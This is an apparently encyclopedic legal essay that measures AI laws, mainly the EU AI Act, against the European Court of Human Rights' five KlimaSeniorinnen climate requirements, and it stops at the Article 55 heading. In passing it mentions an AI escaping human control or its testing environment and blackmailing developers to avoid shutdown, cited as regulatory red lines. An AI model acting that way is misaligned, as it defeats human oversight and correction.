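# National AI laws measured against the KlimaSeniorinnen requirements for state regulation

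## The Swiss climate judgment and its five requirements

On 9 April 2024, in *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had violated the European Convention on Human Rights by doing too little to limit its greenhouse gas emissions. The Court had never before found a state in breach of the Convention over climate change. The case is known as KlimaSeniorinnen, after the association of older Swiss women who brought it. In paragraph 550, the Court listed five things it looks for in a state's climate rules: an overall target with a date and a quantity, intermediate targets, evidence of compliance, updating, and timely action.

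The judges wrote the five requirements for greenhouse gases. In the same years, lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York, South Korea, Japan and China adopted rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and the United Kingdom developed its own approach. The requirements can be used to assess how far such rules protect people against a very large-scale danger. The Court has not used them to assess AI laws, so scoring those laws against them is an analogy, and a poor score does not mean that a state has broken the law.

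### The Convention and the duty to regulate

The European Convention on Human Rights is a 1950 treaty that binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the European Union. The Council's members include all EU states, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. People who believe that a member state has violated their Convention rights may apply to the Court in Strasbourg after seeking a remedy in the national courts. A Grand Chamber of seventeen judges hears the most important cases, and its judgments cannot be appealed.

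A state can violate a right by its own acts, such as a police search of a home without legal grounds, or by failing to act while others do harm. Lawyers call the duty to step in a positive obligation. Since the 1990s the Court has derived positive obligations in environmental cases from Article 2 of the Convention, the right to life, and Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life and the home. Article 8 is relevant to pollution because fumes or waste can damage people's health and make their homes hard to live in. The duty applies whether the state runs the polluting plant or fails to regulate the company that does. It also covers the risks inherent in an activity, so a state may not wait until people are harmed before it regulates.

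In paragraph 538 the Court summarized what it had required in earlier judgments of states that face dangerous activities. The state must put in place laws and an administration designed to protect health and life effectively. The rules must fit the particular activity and its level of risk. They must govern licensing, setting-up, operation, security and supervision, and oblige everyone concerned to take practical measures to protect the people at risk. The state must then apply the rules in practice and on time, since rules "serve little purpose" without enforcement. It must also give people access to essential information for judging the risks to their own health and lives.

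The same paragraph also limits the duty. The Court asks whether the authorities acted with due diligence and considered all the competing interests, but it does not decide exactly what they should have done. It will not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on them, and a state that neglects one measure in its own law may still fulfil its duty by another. Under paragraph 539, the state can decide without complete data on every aspect of a problem, but it needs studies that allow it to predict and evaluate harmful effects in advance.

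The Court calls the room for choice it leaves to national authorities the margin of appreciation. In environmental cases this margin is normally wide, because elected governments, unlike an international court, know local conditions and answer to voters. Under paragraph 543 of KlimaSeniorinnen, states keep a wide margin over means, the policies they adopt to reach their climate goals with the resources they have. They have a narrower margin over aims, which include whether to commit to fighting climate change at all and what objectives to set. The Court narrowed this margin because of the nature and gravity of the threat, and because there was a broad consensus that effective climate protection requires overall reduction targets, an aim governments had already accepted in their own commitments to carbon neutrality.

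### The women's case

The applicants were the association Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and four of its members, born between 1931 and 1942. The association had more than 2,000 members, with an average age of 73. They argued that climate change was making heatwaves more frequent and more intense, that heatwaves raise illness and mortality among older women in particular, and that Swiss targets were too weak to protect them. In November 2016 they asked the federal authorities to cut domestic emissions to at least 25 per cent below the 1990 level by 2020 and at least 50 per cent below it by 2030. The environment department rejected the request in April 2017 for lack of standing. The Federal Administrative Court dismissed their appeal in 2018, and the Federal Supreme Court dismissed a further appeal in May 2020. Hösli and Rehmann (2024), in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*,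 point out that no Swiss court examined the substance of the complaint. They also count 23 outside interventions in Strasbourg, eight of them from European governments.

The Swiss government argued that Switzerland emits about 0.1 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases, so nothing it did or failed to do could by itself have caused the women's suffering. The Court rejected this argument because each state has its own share of responsibility and cannot escape it by pointing to other states. The women also did not have to prove that the harm would not have occurred if Switzerland had acted. A state breaches a positive obligation if its authorities fail to take reasonable measures that "could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm".

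The four individual women lost because the Court found that none of them faced effects so intense that she had a pressing need for individual protection. The Court set this especially high threshold for individuals in climate cases because almost everyone can claim to suffer from climate change to some degree. The association, however, could complain on behalf of its members. The Court found a violation of Article 8 by sixteen votes to one. The dissenter, Judge Tim Eicke, thought the majority had created a new right. All seventeen judges found that the Swiss courts had denied the association access to justice. The Court left open whether the right to life applied and examined the climate complaint under Article 8 alone.

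### The list in paragraph 550

The Court derived from Article 8 a primary duty to adopt, and apply in practice, regulations capable of mitigating climate change. Each state must make substantial and progressive cuts in its greenhouse gas emissions, with a view to reaching net neutrality within, in principle, three decades. Net neutrality, or carbon neutrality, is the point at which a country removes as much greenhouse gas from the air as it still emits. Paragraph 549 requires the state to set its targets and timelines in a binding national framework, and on that wording a strategy paper or a ministerial announcement would not be enough. The framework must serve as the basis for the measures that follow, which the state must then carry out.

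Paragraph 550 sets out a test that is softer than it first appears. The Court examines whether the competent legislative, executive or judicial authorities "have had due regard to the need to" do five things.

Under (a), the overall target, the state must adopt general measures that set a date for carbon neutrality and the carbon budget that remains until then, or quantify its future emissions by an equivalent method. A carbon budget is the total carbon dioxide that the world, or one country, can still emit while keeping warming below a chosen limit. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, found that warming rises almost in a straight line with cumulative human emissions of carbon dioxide, so a limit on temperature implies a limit on total emissions. The IPCC estimated that, from the beginning of 2020, the world could emit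 400 billion tonnes for a 67 per cent chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C, or 300 billion tonnes for an 83 per cent chance.

The Court wanted a quantity as well as a date because a date alone doesn't limit how much a country emits before reaching it. Take a country that emits one unit a year. If it cuts in a straight line to zero over thirty years, it emits 15 units along the way. If it changes nothing for twenty years and then cuts in a straight line to zero over the last ten, it still reaches neutrality on the promised date, but it emits 25 units and contributes two thirds more to warming. In Verfassungsblog's *KlimaSeniorinnen and its Progeny* (2026), Darian Pavli, a judge of the Court, makes the related point that the world has a limited emissions budget, and that unless states convert it in some way into national or regional budgets, their combined emissions will not stay within it.

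Under (b), intermediate targets, the state must set interim reduction targets and pathways, by sector or by some other method, that are capable in principle of meeting the overall national goal in time. Interim targets are therefore judged only in relation to the overall target in (a), and a series of modest steps that fall far short of it would not meet the requirement. Pavli gives two reasons for the requirement. Delay shifts the larger sacrifices on to the next generation, and a transformation of the whole economy is unlikely to succeed at the last minute through "some miraculous policy or new technology".

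Under (c), evidence of compliance, the authorities show whether they have met the targets in (a) and (b) or are in the process of meeting them. The state must provide this evidence, although companies may supply the raw data, such as fuel sales and factory figures for a national emissions inventory. The government still has to add up those figures and compare the total with the target to show whether the country is on course. Switzerland had such evidence, because its Federal Office for the Environment reviewed the 2020 target and reported that the country had missed it.

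Requirement (d), updating, also concerns the targets, which the state must keep current with due diligence and on the basis of the best available evidence. Switzerland, for example, set its goal for 2020 with the aim of keeping warming below 2°C. By the time of the judgment, states had resolved to pursue 1.5°C, and a cut that might once have looked sufficient no longer did.

Only requirement (e), timely action, can apply without a target. It requires the authorities to act in good time and in an appropriate and consistent manner, both when they devise their rules and when they implement them. The Court drew this standard from a 2011 judgment against Romania, which concerned an elderly woman attacked by stray dogs in Bucharest.

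The order of the list therefore matters. A state without a quantified overall target fails (a), and it also has no target for its interim steps to lead to, to report progress against or to update. Its laws may contain many interim duties, reports and reviews, but, read literally, paragraph 550 requires ones tied to the overall target.

Under paragraph 551, however, the Court's assessment is "of an overall nature", so a shortcoming in one respect does not necessarily put a state outside its margin of appreciation. The requirements are factors to weigh together, but the Court did not say how much weight each carries or set a threshold for compliance.

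States have two duties in addition to the five requirements. First, they must supplement emissions cuts with adaptation measures against the most severe or imminent effects, such as protection for vulnerable people during heatwaves. Second, they must provide the procedural safeguards described in paragraph 554. The authorities must publish the information they hold that is important for making and carrying out the rules, including the conclusions of relevant studies, so that people can assess the risk they face. They must also have procedures for considering the views of the public, and especially the interests of those at risk, when making decisions.

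### How Switzerland failed

The Court judged Swiss law as it stood on 14 February 2024, starting with the country's past record. The CO2 Act of 2011 required Switzerland to cut emissions by 20 per cent from the 1990 level by 2020. The Swiss government had itself noted in 2009 that, according to the science at the time, industrialised countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40 per cent by that date. The target was low from the start, and Switzerland still missed it.

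The size of Switzerland's shortfall is less clear than the judgment suggests. The Court compared the 20 per cent target with a reduction of around 11 per cent, but that figure is the average for 2013 to 2020, and the corresponding average target is 15.8 per cent. In 2020 itself, emissions were about 19 per cent below the 1990 level. The government called this a negligible miss, though it conceded that a mild winter and the pandemic had helped. The Court did not discuss the 19 per cent figure in its assessment. It took the 11 per cent as a sign that past action had been insufficient. Comparing the two averages supports the same conclusion, but the gap is smaller.

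The larger problem was the period after 2020. The government had proposed a new act that would have halved emissions by 2030, partly through measures abroad, but voters rejected it in a referendum in June 2021. The government said they had objected to the means rather than the goal. The Court replied that the rejection had left a gap in the law, however a country organises its lawmaking. Parliament then filled the gap piece by piece.

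| Period | Swiss rule when the Court decided | The Court's objection |
|---|---|---|
| To 2020 | 20 per cent below 1990 by 2020 | Too low for the science of the time, and missed |
| 2021 to 2024 | A further 1.5 per cent a year | A stopgap that left the following years open |
| 2025 to 2030 | None | No targets and no measures |
| 2031 to 2050 | 75 per cent below 1990 by 2040, net zero by 2050 | Not yet in force, and concrete measures still to come |

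The last row describes the Climate Act, which Parliament passed in September 2022 and voters approved in June 2023. It set a final date, interim targets and indicative values for buildings, transport and industry, which is much of what (a) and (b) call for. But it lacked concrete measures for reaching those goals. Under section 11, the government was to propose them to Parliament "in good time", mainly for inclusion in the CO2 Act, which the Court had already found inadequate. The Court acknowledged that the new act promised significant progress, but given the urgency it had "difficulty accepting" that a mere commitment to legislate satisfied the duty to protect people effectively. A state can therefore fail in this duty even after writing its goals into law, if the measures to reach them are not in place when people need them.

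Switzerland had never calculated a carbon budget. The government maintained that there is no established method for dividing the world's budget among countries, and that its national policy came close to a budget in any case. The association calculated one itself. If the global budget were shared equally per person, Switzerland could emit 0.44 billion tonnes from 2020 onwards for a 67 per cent chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C, or 0.11 per cent of the global figure. Assuming emissions cuts of 34 per cent by 2030 and 75 per cent by 2040, the country would use up its share by about 2034, some sixteen years before its net-zero target date. For an 83 per cent chance, the share would shrink to 0.33 billion tonnes and run out around 2030.

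The Court objected that the state had produced no figure at all, so it did not need to adopt these figures as the correct Swiss budget, and it did not. It was "not convinced" that a framework could be effective without quantified limits on national emissions, and it doubted that Switzerland's pledges under the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate could make up for their absence. Disagreement about method did not excuse the lack of a figure. The Court agreed with Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which in 2021 had rejected the argument that the calculation was impossible, and it noted that EU climate law provides for indicative budgets.

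The Court concluded that Switzerland had critical gaps in its regulatory framework, had missed past targets, and had failed to act in good time and in an appropriate and consistent manner. The only gap in the framework that it singled out there was the lack of quantification. In the paragraph just before, it said it could hardly regard Switzerland as complying with Article 8 without any domestic measure "attempting to quantify" the remaining carbon budget. This comes close to making quantification indispensable. But paragraph 551 still applies, and because Switzerland failed in several ways at once, the Court never had to decide whether the lack of quantification alone would have breached Article 8. The word "attempting" also suggests that an honest estimate with a debatable method would have counted in the state's favour. The Court made no separate findings on (c) and (d).

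The Court awarded €80,000 in costs but left Switzerland to choose its own measures, supervised by the Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the Council of Europe's member states. Wewerinke-Singh (2025), who had intervened in the case, describes what followed in *Climate Protection Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights*. Revised Swiss laws took effect on 1 January 2025 with the aim of halving emissions by 2030. Switzerland reported that it now complied, and argued that carbon budgets were scientifically contested. In March 2025 the Committee asked for more information, including whether the country would establish a quantifiable carbon budget. The new legislation, which covered the years to 2030, had not settled the question of total emissions. According to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*,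 the Committee requested a further report for 2026 because implementation remained insufficient. Verfassungsblog noted in June 2026 that Switzerland was still the only state whose climate duties the Court had judged on the merits, so its case is the only example of the Court applying the five requirements.

### Frontier models and training compute

Climate law measures greenhouse gas in tonnes, whereas AI laws that deal with the most severe dangers use a measure of the computing power that goes into making a model. These laws mainly cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability that developers have reached. A general-purpose model can write, program, analyse and plan across many fields, so its dangerous uses are hard to list in advance. Lawmakers have therefore tended to attach duties to the model itself, and they need a test for which models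 to include.

The usual test is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For the language models behind today's chatbots, a common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the model's parameters (its adjustable internal values) times the number of tokens (units of text) it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in its strictest class for such models, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

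Compute is a practical legal test because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and developers can estimate the amount before training starts. Capability tests require a trained model. A compute threshold also exempts the many small developers who could never afford such a large training run. But compute is only a proxy for capability. Better training methods produce more capable models from the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold gradually misses models that lawmakers would have wanted to cover. The threshold also determines only which developers a law covers, and does not limit how much compute they may use or how much danger their models may create.

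## Whether the five requirements can be applied to AI

### The argument for a duty to regulate AI

The Court has not ruled on whether human rights law obliges states to regulate frontier models. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have this duty under the right to life, which appears in the European Convention and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty. This right binds only states, so a private developer does not violate it by training a dangerous model. But states have a positive obligation to prevent deaths that others may cause, so on this argument they must regulate the developer. The Court has also applied this obligation to natural disasters, where the threat does not come from a person, and Druzin and colleagues conclude that it would cover an AI system that had escaped human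 control.

Uncertainty about the risk makes the requirements hard to apply to AI. When someone complains that the police failed to prevent a killing, the Court asks whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the victim's life. Nobody can show that human extinction by AI is such a risk. Druzin and colleagues rely instead on the precautionary principle, under which a state should not use incomplete science as a reason to delay measures against serious and irreversible harm. In support, they cite the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the UN covenant. The Committee has said that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" even if nobody dies, and in *Daniel Billy v. Australia* it considered dangers that rising seas would pose in ten to fifteen years.

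Druzin and colleagues also cite Strasbourg judgments about a waste tip and a reservoir, in which the duty arose from the danger of the activity itself. These cases support the argument less than they seem to, because methane had already exploded at the tip and water from the reservoir had already flooded the applicants' homes by the time they reached the Court, so the judges knew exactly what the danger was. KlimaSeniorinnen supports the argument better. In paragraph 513, the Court said that in climate cases a "real and imminent" risk may mean a "serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to life", with some closeness in time. An applicant worried about AI would still have to show that the threat is ascertainable.

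Opponents of early regulation, such as the legal scholar John McGinnis, argue that the benefits of AI are certain and the existential risks speculative, so regulators should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues reply by citing Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, who accepts a version of it for catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate, provided regulators choose the cheapest measures that achieve their purpose. His concession justifies inexpensive precautions more readily than expensive ones, so the case for regulation depends heavily on what the regulation contains. Druzin and colleagues repeat the Court's general formula for dangerous activities, from licensing to supervision, and invite others to work out the specific form, for which the five requirements are one candidate.

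### Dangerous activities and accumulating risks

The duties that the Court summarised in paragraph 538 come from cases about waste, mining and similar hazards, and they are not specific to any one technology. If training or releasing a frontier model is a dangerous activity, a state needs to adopt and enforce rules that fit the level of risk. One could apply these general duties to AI without also applying the five requirements, which the Court set out for climate change.

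Rules for each dangerous site do not control the total danger. Suppose a regulator allows every developer to run a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe. With one developer, the yearly risk is 1 per cent. With ten, it is about 9.6 per cent if their accidents are independent, even though every developer has obeyed the rule. A carbon budget solves the same problem for emissions by fixing the total before anyone divides it up. The Court's reasons for supervising climate policy also apply partly to AI. In paragraph 420, it observed that future generations will bear the consequences of today's failures without any say in today's decisions, and that short-term interests may therefore prevail. Future generations would also bear the consequences of an irreversible AI catastrophe without having had a say in the decisions that led to it.

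The judgment also contains an argument against applying the requirements to AI. The Court explained why it could not treat climate change like its older environmental cases, in which harm came from an identifiable source where the state could apply safety measures. Greenhouse gases come from industry, transport, housing and farming and cause harm only through their combined total, so the state has to plan across the whole economy. Frontier AI looks more like the older cases. A small number of companies train the models in known data centres that a regulator can inspect. On this view, paragraph 538 is the right standard for AI, because the Court wrote paragraph 550 for harm that builds up from sources across the economy.

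This is a good argument about an accident with a single model inside a single company. It is weaker where risk accumulates across many developers. It is also weaker where a developer publishes a model's weights, the internal values that let anyone run a copy, because there is then no longer one source to control.

The Court's reasoning in KlimaSeniorinnen suggests that the five requirements could be adapted to AI. In paragraph 422, the Court said that "directly transposing" its environmental case law to climate change would be neither adequate nor appropriate. It drew "some inspiration" from the principles in those earlier cases and adapted them. The Court would therefore be unlikely to copy carbon budgets into AI law, but it might well ask what purpose each requirement serves and what would serve that purpose for AI.

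### Science, treaties and units of measurement

Paragraph 546 ties the climate duty to the states' international commitments, above all the Paris Agreement, and to the findings of the IPCC. Both rely on a unit of measurement, the tonne of carbon dioxide. AI governance has only weaker counterparts to these commitments, findings and unit.

The Court gave the IPCC special weight because its independent experts follow a rigorous method, review one another's work and correct errors. No government in the case disputed their findings. The closest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, a research review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the expert group that writes it, and the first full edition appeared in January 2025. The United Nations now also has a scientific panel on AI. According to The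 Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026), the panel concluded in a preliminary report that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the understanding needed to govern them.

A court could cite these bodies as evidence that the danger deserves attention, but they do not provide a figure comparable to a carbon budget. The IPCC can estimate the world's remaining carbon budget, whereas AI researchers have no agreed estimate of how likely a catastrophe is or how much a given safeguard reduces that likelihood. The lack of such estimates does not excuse a state from studying the hazard, but it makes an adequate overall target much harder to define.

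There is even less agreement internationally. The Council of Europe adopted an AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, in May 2024. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, shows how negotiators reduced its content. Early drafts regulated private companies directly and gave people specific rights, such as human review. The final text sets out general principles, applies to most private companies only through the states and contains no risk categories. The experts who first studied the idea preferred a framework treaty because more states would join it, while detailed duties might be premature and rigid rules could obstruct innovation. In the article, published in December 2025, Stoyanova counted eleven Council of Europe members among the signatories, along with the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Uruguay and Israel.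 None had ratified the treaty.

The UN climate convention of 1992 was also a framework treaty, and binding national limits on emissions came only with the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. AI diplomacy may be at a similar stage. However, the Court ruled against Switzerland after three decades of climate agreements.

Calls for a stronger agreement have not yet produced one. Druzin and colleagues recount that in January 2024 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged world leaders at Davos to adopt a governance model for the existential threat from AI. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026, with an independent body to enforce them. A year later, The Next Web reported that no such agreement existed. If states reach one, a court will be able to rely on something closer to the Paris Agreement.

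The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, has suggested what a shared limit might be. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 he said AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. This limit is not numerical, but a state could write it into law once it had defined the tests.

A numerical limit on capability would need something to measure. One existing measure for language models is perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, one takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, averages the negative logarithms and raises *e* to the result:

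perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ))

A perplexity of 8 means that a model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Perplexity, however, measures only how well a model predicts text. A company could use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, to make its models much better at acting in the world with little change in their perplexity.

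Even a perfect measure of capability would be less useful for regulation than the tonne of emissions. Emissions from different factories can be added together, and climate scientists know roughly how much warming the total will cause. Adding the perplexities of two models gives a meaningless number, and nobody knows how many more deaths to expect when perplexity falls by a given amount.

Some safety regulators limit risk itself. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), suggested that an industrial hazard should normally impose no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year on a member of the public. Engineers can estimate this risk for a chemical plant partly from records of how often valves and pipes fail. No comparable records exist for frontier models, so a government could write such a limit for AI today but would struggle to show that anyone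 was complying with it.

These differences affect a state's margin of appreciation. Governments have accepted no common goal for AI comparable to carbon neutrality, so a state that declined to set a numerical limit on AI risk would probably stay within its margin. It would be more likely to exceed that margin if it had no rules for a recognised danger or failed to enforce the rules it had.

### Objections to the judgment itself

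The criticisms of the original list would also apply to an AI version. Judge Eicke agreed with the majority that climate change is grave and urgent, but objected that they had imposed a duty the member states never accepted. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had repeatedly proposed a protocol on the right to a healthy environment, and governments had declined to adopt one. He also doubted that the Court could assess whether states met the requirements. The Swiss climate report then before UN reviewers ran to 297 pages, and the team for an earlier Swiss submission had 21 experts. He thought the Court especially unsuited to judging (d), whether a state has kept its targets in line with the best available evidence.

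Judge Eicke, who dissented, would have found only a denial of access to court and, "at a push", a breach of procedural duties such as giving people the information they need to take part in policymaking. The procedural duties would transfer to AI most easily, because even he accepts them and they require neither a target nor a unit of measurement.

He warned that a state would often have replaced its law by the time the Court reviewed it, and this warning applies with more force to AI. The Swiss case took almost seven and a half years from the first request to the judgment. At that pace, a case that began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would end in about April 2030. This is a reason to doubt that Strasbourg could supervise AI policy, but legislators and critics can still use the five requirements today.

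*In Search for the Content of States' Positive Obligations* (Stoyanova, 2025) gives the most detailed academic criticism. Stoyanova argues that when a court finds that a state failed to act, it should identify what the state could have done and how that would have reduced the harm. The Court's "real prospect" test calls for this kind of analysis, but the Court did not apply it in the four and a half pages on Switzerland's breach. The Court also did not weigh the costs of cutting emissions, although it had said that states need not carry a disproportionate burden.

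Stoyanova also finds the line between aims and means unstable, because any measure becomes an aim if it is described abstractly enough. For example, a rule that developers must test models for dangerous capabilities before release sounds like a means, on which states have a wide margin, while a rule that the state must ensure that only safe models reach the public sounds like an aim, on which the margin may be narrow. A government could defend the same law as a choice of means while its critics attacked it as a failure to set an aim. In Stoyanova's analysis, paragraph 550 itself mixes review of how authorities decided (whether they had "due regard" to certain needs) with review of what they decided (the targets it lists).

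A deeper objection is that catastrophic AI risk threatens everyone rather than particular victims. Climate change raised the same difficulty in KlimaSeniorinnen, where the association won although none of the four women qualified as a victim. In Stoyanova's view, this turns a law that protects individuals into one that protects the general interest. Stoyanova expects that the new approach to associations could spread to "many other areas characterised by systemic and structural harms". But the Court justified it by the special character of climate change as a common concern of humankind, so an association that campaigns on AI could not count on the same treatment.

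Judge Pavli, defending the judgment on Verfassungsblog in June 2026, answers that legal systems often create collective remedies for widespread harm, as in competition, consumer and data protection law, where each person may lose too little to sue alone. Pavli also treats the climate duty as quite specific. Other international courts have mostly required states to exercise due diligence, whereas a duty to reach net zero emissions by about mid-century comes close to an obligation to achieve a result. The Court looks at total progress and leaves the mix of measures to each state.

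Pavli's defence answers much of the complaint about vagueness, but only for the climate, because it relies on a planetary crisis, agreed temperature limits and the global carbon budget that follows from them. Without an agreed number, a duty to keep AI risk low would be as abstract as Stoyanova fears, unless the law defined the dangers and the required safeguards in some other way.

### The later climate rulings

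The Court decided five climate applications in 2025 and found four of them inadmissible, according to Columbia Law School's *The ECtHR's Climate Jurisprudence in 2025* (2026). The fifth, *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*, concerned licences to explore for oil and gas. The applicants said that Norway had granted the licences without properly assessing the environmental impact (Heri and Jamali, *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg*, 2025). On 28 October 2025 the Court unanimously found no violation.

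The European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning Norway* (2025) requires a state to carry out an "adequate, timely and comprehensive" assessment, in good faith and on the best available science. The law firm Loyens & Loeff's *The core of the Greenpeace Nordic v. Norway ruling* adds that the state must do this before it authorises a potentially dangerous activity. The natural AI counterpart is an evaluation of a frontier model's dangerous capabilities before the state permits its release. But a state that does not license models makes no decision to which this duty could apply.

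The ruling also leaves some freedom over timing. According to the Registry's summary of *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (European Court of Human Rights, 2025), a deferred assessment was not inherently insufficient, and affected people could challenge the authorisation of a project. By analogy, a state might assess a model in time even after its developer had trained it, provided the developer could not release it before the result. That would work for dangers that arise from public use, but not for those that arise inside the company during training.

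In *Fliegenschnee and Others v. Austria*, three individuals and an association asked for a ban on the sale of fossil fuels. The European Court of Human Rights' *Inadmissibility decision concerning Austria* (2025) records that the individuals had not shown that climate change affected them personally. Strasbourg Observers (2026) points out that they filed their case before KlimaSeniorinnen and could not argue it under the new test for victims, which partly excuses them. The decision also addressed the substance of the claim. The ECHR Blog's *Learning from Inadmissibility* (2025) reads it as excluding fossil fuel bans based on human rights. Verfassungsblog cites Pavli's account that the Convention gives no right to a particular set of mitigation measures, and quotes no exception. On these readings, nobody could use the Convention to demand a halt to frontier training, or any other single policy,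 as long as the state's rules were adequate overall.

The Austrian decision changed little about the five requirements themselves. *High Thresholds and Wide Margins*, a commentary on the case in Verfassungsblog, concludes that the Court neither demanded more than before nor withdrew what it had required in 2024.

### Which states the Convention binds

The Convention binds the United Kingdom and each of the 27 EU member states. Their residents could in principle complain to the Strasbourg court about weak AI rules, if they met its conditions for victim status. The duty would also cover models that companies train outside a state's territory. As Eicke noted in his dissent, the majority's climate duty extends to emissions from producing the goods a country imports. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so British and European rules on models from abroad would matter as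 much as rules for local companies.

The EU is not a party to the Convention, although it has long planned to join, so nobody can bring a Strasbourg case against it over the AI Act. A member state remains answerable for what it does under EU law. But if EU law leaves the state no choice, the Court presumes that the state respected the Convention, because the EU protects fundamental rights to a comparable standard. This presumption of equivalent protection comes from *Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005). An applicant can rebut it by showing that the protection was manifestly deficient in the particular case.

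Where the AI Act gives national authorities a choice, the presumption does not apply and the state is responsible under the Convention as usual. Whether the presumption covers gaps in the Act is less clear. The Court developed it for things that EU law obliges states to do, in a case where Ireland had seized an aircraft under EU sanctions. A complaint about missing AI rules would instead concern protection that EU law does not provide. A government might reply that the Act prevents it from adding stricter rules.

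The Convention does not bind California, New York, South Korea, Japan or China, so the five requirements can only serve as a yardstick for their laws. The broader duty that Druzin and colleagues propose would reach further. The United States, Japan and South Korea have ratified the UN covenant. China has signed but not ratified it, though Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life binds every state as customary law. Neither the covenant nor customary law contains anything like requirements (a) to (e).

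### The two readings and the scores

The Court has not written an AI version of its list, so the list has to be adapted, and there are two reasonable ways to do that. A strict reading requires a dated, quantified limit on AI risk itself. A loose reading accepts dated legal duties and defined risk thresholds instead. The strict reading is more faithful to the purpose of a carbon budget, which is to limit total emissions, but the loose reading is closer to what a court could reasonably expect now, given the state of the science and the principle in paragraph 547 that rules must fit the specific features of their subject.

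| Requirement | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| (a) overall target | A law sets a date and a maximum total risk from frontier models | From a set date, a law obliges developers to reduce severe risks above a threshold that it defines |
| (b) intermediate targets | Dated interim limits lead down to the maximum | Duties begin in dated stages, or tighten at defined levels of capability or risk |
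| (c) evidence of compliance | The state publishes estimates of total risk and compares them with the limits | A public authority checks whether developers fulfil their duties and publishes what it finds |
| (d) updating | The state revises the limits regularly on the best available evidence | An authority must review duties and thresholds regularly, and someone has the power to change them |
| (e) timely action | Enforceable rules applied before developers released models that the law itself treats as posing severe risks | The state kept its own legal deadlines and left no gap in protection when it moved one |

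A state scores "met" if its rules contain everything in the relevant cell, "partly met" if they contain a substantial part of it, and "not met" otherwise. For example, under the loose reading of (a), a state scores "partly met" if its law defines catastrophic risk but requires developers only to publish their safety plans, because a developer could comply by publishing a plan that says it does very little. Under (c), a state scores "partly met" if companies send reports to a regulator that does not check them. Under (d), it scores "partly met" if its rules create a duty to review them but no power to change them.

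Neither a training-compute threshold nor a death toll in a definition of catastrophe limits how likely a catastrophe may become, so neither counts towards the strict version of (a). Because (b), (c) and (d) refer back to the overall target in (a), none of them can score higher than (a) under the strict reading.

Paragraph 549 requires a binding framework, so a policy paper alone is rated "not met" on (a) and (b). Official practice without a statute can be rated at most "partly met" on (c), (d) and (e), because a later government could end it without changing the law.

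No total score counts as a pass. The Court weighs the requirements together, and its "due regard" test is more lenient than either reading, so a state with several scores of "not met" might still persuade the judges that it had stayed within its margin of appreciation.

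## The text of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. As an EU regulation, it applies directly in all 27 member states and has the binding form that paragraph 549 of KlimaSeniorinnen requires. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as software that ranks job applicants. Chapter V concerns the general-purpose models on which many of those products run, and contains the rules on the largest dangers.

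In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed duties for some high-risk products. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the only paragraph it rewrote in Chapter V is about codes of practice.

### Models with systemic risk

The strictest rules in Chapter V apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A risk is systemic if it arises from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market because of their reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, and can spread at scale.

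A model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Article 51*, in the consolidated text published by the European Commission, presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, unless its provider shows otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

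Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the provider may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission is not convinced, the model stays in the class. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date.

These duties apply to any provider that offers its model in the EU, including one based in California or Beijing. But Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Article 3 defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. A developer that trains a dangerous model and never offers it to anyone in the EU therefore has no duties under Chapter V. This leaves a gap for dangers that arise inside a company, such as theft of an unreleased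 model. Article 55 does cover systemic risks from a model's development, which is hard to reconcile with the exemption. One possible reading is that a provider must address development risks for any model it intends to release.

### The four duties in Article 55

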